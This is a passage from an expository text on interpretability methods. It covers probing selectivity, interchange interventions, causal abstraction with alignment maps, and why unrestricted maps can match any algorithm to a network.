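Control tasks also have limitations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises, so the task is a poor imitation of a linguistic one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was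 the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

*Probing via Prompting* traces the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random tags. This assumption is false for injective states, because the state determines the word and the word determines its random tag. Information about the random tags is therefore as fully present as information about the real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. In an injective model, it can mean only that the property is easier for the probe to learn than random tags are.

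Researchers have also tried to account for a probe's capacity. Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the states, so a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule scores worse. Another approach reports the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity instead of choosing one level. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the field never settled how to choose a probe.

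Some recent work reduces the problem by fixing the probe in advance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses the difference between the average states of two contrasting sets of examples as a probe on other data, without further training. It compares the result with two controls, random labels and random directions. The controls differ more in spread than in average, so the paper scales each comparison by its control's spread.

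### Present, decodable and used

A simple probe can decode a property that the model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights. A linear probe can read the gender perfectly, yet removing the neuron would not change any output. Conversely, a model may use information that a linear probe cannot decode. For example, a later layer might compute the parity of three bits, which a logistic probe on those bits misses completely.

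A property of the prompt is present in a state if the state determines it. If the map from prompts to states is injective, every property of the prompt is present. Whether a property can be decoded depends on the family of decoders and the available data. The model's use of that property depends on what the later layers compute, and testing for it requires an intervention.

A common method, the interchange intervention, runs the model on two inputs. The model should continue "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The researcher replaces part of the first input's hidden state with the corresponding part of the second's, then runs the rest of the model. If "is" becomes "are", the replaced part affects the verb. Replacing the entire state of a layer would always produce the second input's output, so it would not show which part matters.

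Usually no prompt produces the mixed state. Injectivity applies only to states that prompts produce, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do with a mixed one. Injectivity also rules out a simple way of proving that a model ignores something. If "key" and "keys" led to identical states throughout a layer, later layers could not respond to the difference. This never happens in an injective model, so researchers have to show that the model ignores a difference that is still there.

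### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from single properties to whole algorithms. The algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For the task with four vectors, one candidate algorithm checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then compares the results. A network implements the algorithm if changing a part of the network always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

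*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a small ReLU network in which two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first variable. An interchange intervention on the pair has the same effect as replacing that variable.

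In larger networks, individual neurons rarely correspond to variables so neatly. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates, apply $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network continue from the resulting state. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and others, trains $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches on test data. In the original method $\phi$ is a rotation, but the general definition also allows nonlinear maps.

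### Why unrestricted maps always succeed

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. They assume that there are at most countably many inputs, as with text, and that every layer is injective on them. They also assume that, in every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden state, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables.

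For example, with four prompts and a hidden state of two coordinates, the proof uses a $\phi$ that maps the prompts' states to $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$. Each coordinate alone then identifies the prompt, and therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Suppose an intervention replaces the first coordinate of prompt 2 with that of prompt 3, giving $(3,2)$. No prompt has this pair, so we can choose which hidden state $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to it. The pair also identifies the intervention, so we can work out what the algorithm would output. If that output is "yes", we let $\phi^{-1}$ send $(3,2)$ to an unused hidden state at which the network outputs "yes". Repeating this for every mixed pair makes the network agree with the algorithm under every intervention.

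The map has become a lookup table, so the match gives no evidence about how the network computes its answers. The construction requires injectivity. If prompts 3 and 4 had the same state, interventions with either one would give the same result, and no map could match an algorithm that treats them differently. Injectivity rules out such shared states, which removes one way a false hypothesis could have failed.

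This weakens the claim that injectivity gives causal analyses a sound foundation. Injectivity does guarantee that the state contains enough information to determine any variable that the algorithm computes from the prompt. *Parasite Features* relies on this guarantee when it assumes that a formal requirement of causal abstraction holds. But the guarantee applies to every algorithm, including those that the network does not follow. Sutter and colleagues proved injectivity only for untrained transformers. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also covers training, so it extends the problem to trained transformers.

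### Experiments with trained and random networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. Their nonlinear maps used reversible blocks similar to those in i-RevNet.

On the task with four vectors, the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Linear maps matched the two-equalities algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which could suggest that the variables are mainly in the early layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

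Another algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector, stayed near 50% with every type of map. A nonlinear map reached over 99% on a training set of 1,000 examples, but with 1.28 million examples it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues infer that the map was too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's single variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

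The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map's accuracy was nearly perfect before, during and after this, so it did not show when the model learned the task. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's. The nonlinear map failed to align one of five other training runs of this model, a failure that Sutter and colleagues attribute mainly to poor training of the map.

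### Restricting the maps and testing on new inputs

If only linear maps are allowed, the proof no longer applies, and the Pythia results suggest that linear maps distinguish trained models from random ones. But this restriction assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding in this case but say they cannot justify it formally. They also cite growing evidence of nonlinear encoding.

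Some of that evidence is compatible with linear maps. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If the circle lies in a plane, a rotation can isolate that plane, and replacing its two coordinates changes the day. A linear map fails only when no linear subspace separates the variable from the rest of the state.

Another response is to require that the map work on inputs unlike those used to train it, since a lookup table has no entries for new inputs. However, the 100% result on random models already came from sentences outside the training set. Those sentences used some of the same names, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the test with entirely different names. The nonlinear map then failed on the random model but was still perfect on the trained one, where the linear map also did reasonably well.

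This is the best evidence that causal abstraction can detect something real about a trained model without assuming linearity. It also shows that the test data must differ from the training data in the right way, since new sentences were not enough. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the choice of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. They compare the problem to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, in which a loose enough mapping lets a physical system count as implementing almost any computation.

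*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first records the subject's gender, with −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. "The man next to the counter" gives $(-2, -1)$ and "The woman next to the counter" gives $(2, -1)$, so both lead to "is".

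If we rotate the coordinates by 45° and replace the part of the man's state along the direction $(1, 1)$ with the corresponding part of the woman's, we add $(2, 2)$ to the man's state and get $(0, 1)$, so the verb becomes "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because the rotation has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that changes the output. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search finds such false features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

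Makelov and colleagues earlier described a related illusion, in which an intervention activates a direction that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not necessarily a mistake. In the new example, the direction that controls the verb is active on ordinary inputs, and the model uses it, but not for gender. Intervening on each coordinate separately would expose the error, because changing only the gender leaves the verb the same. In a real model, researchers would first have to identify the two directions the map combined.
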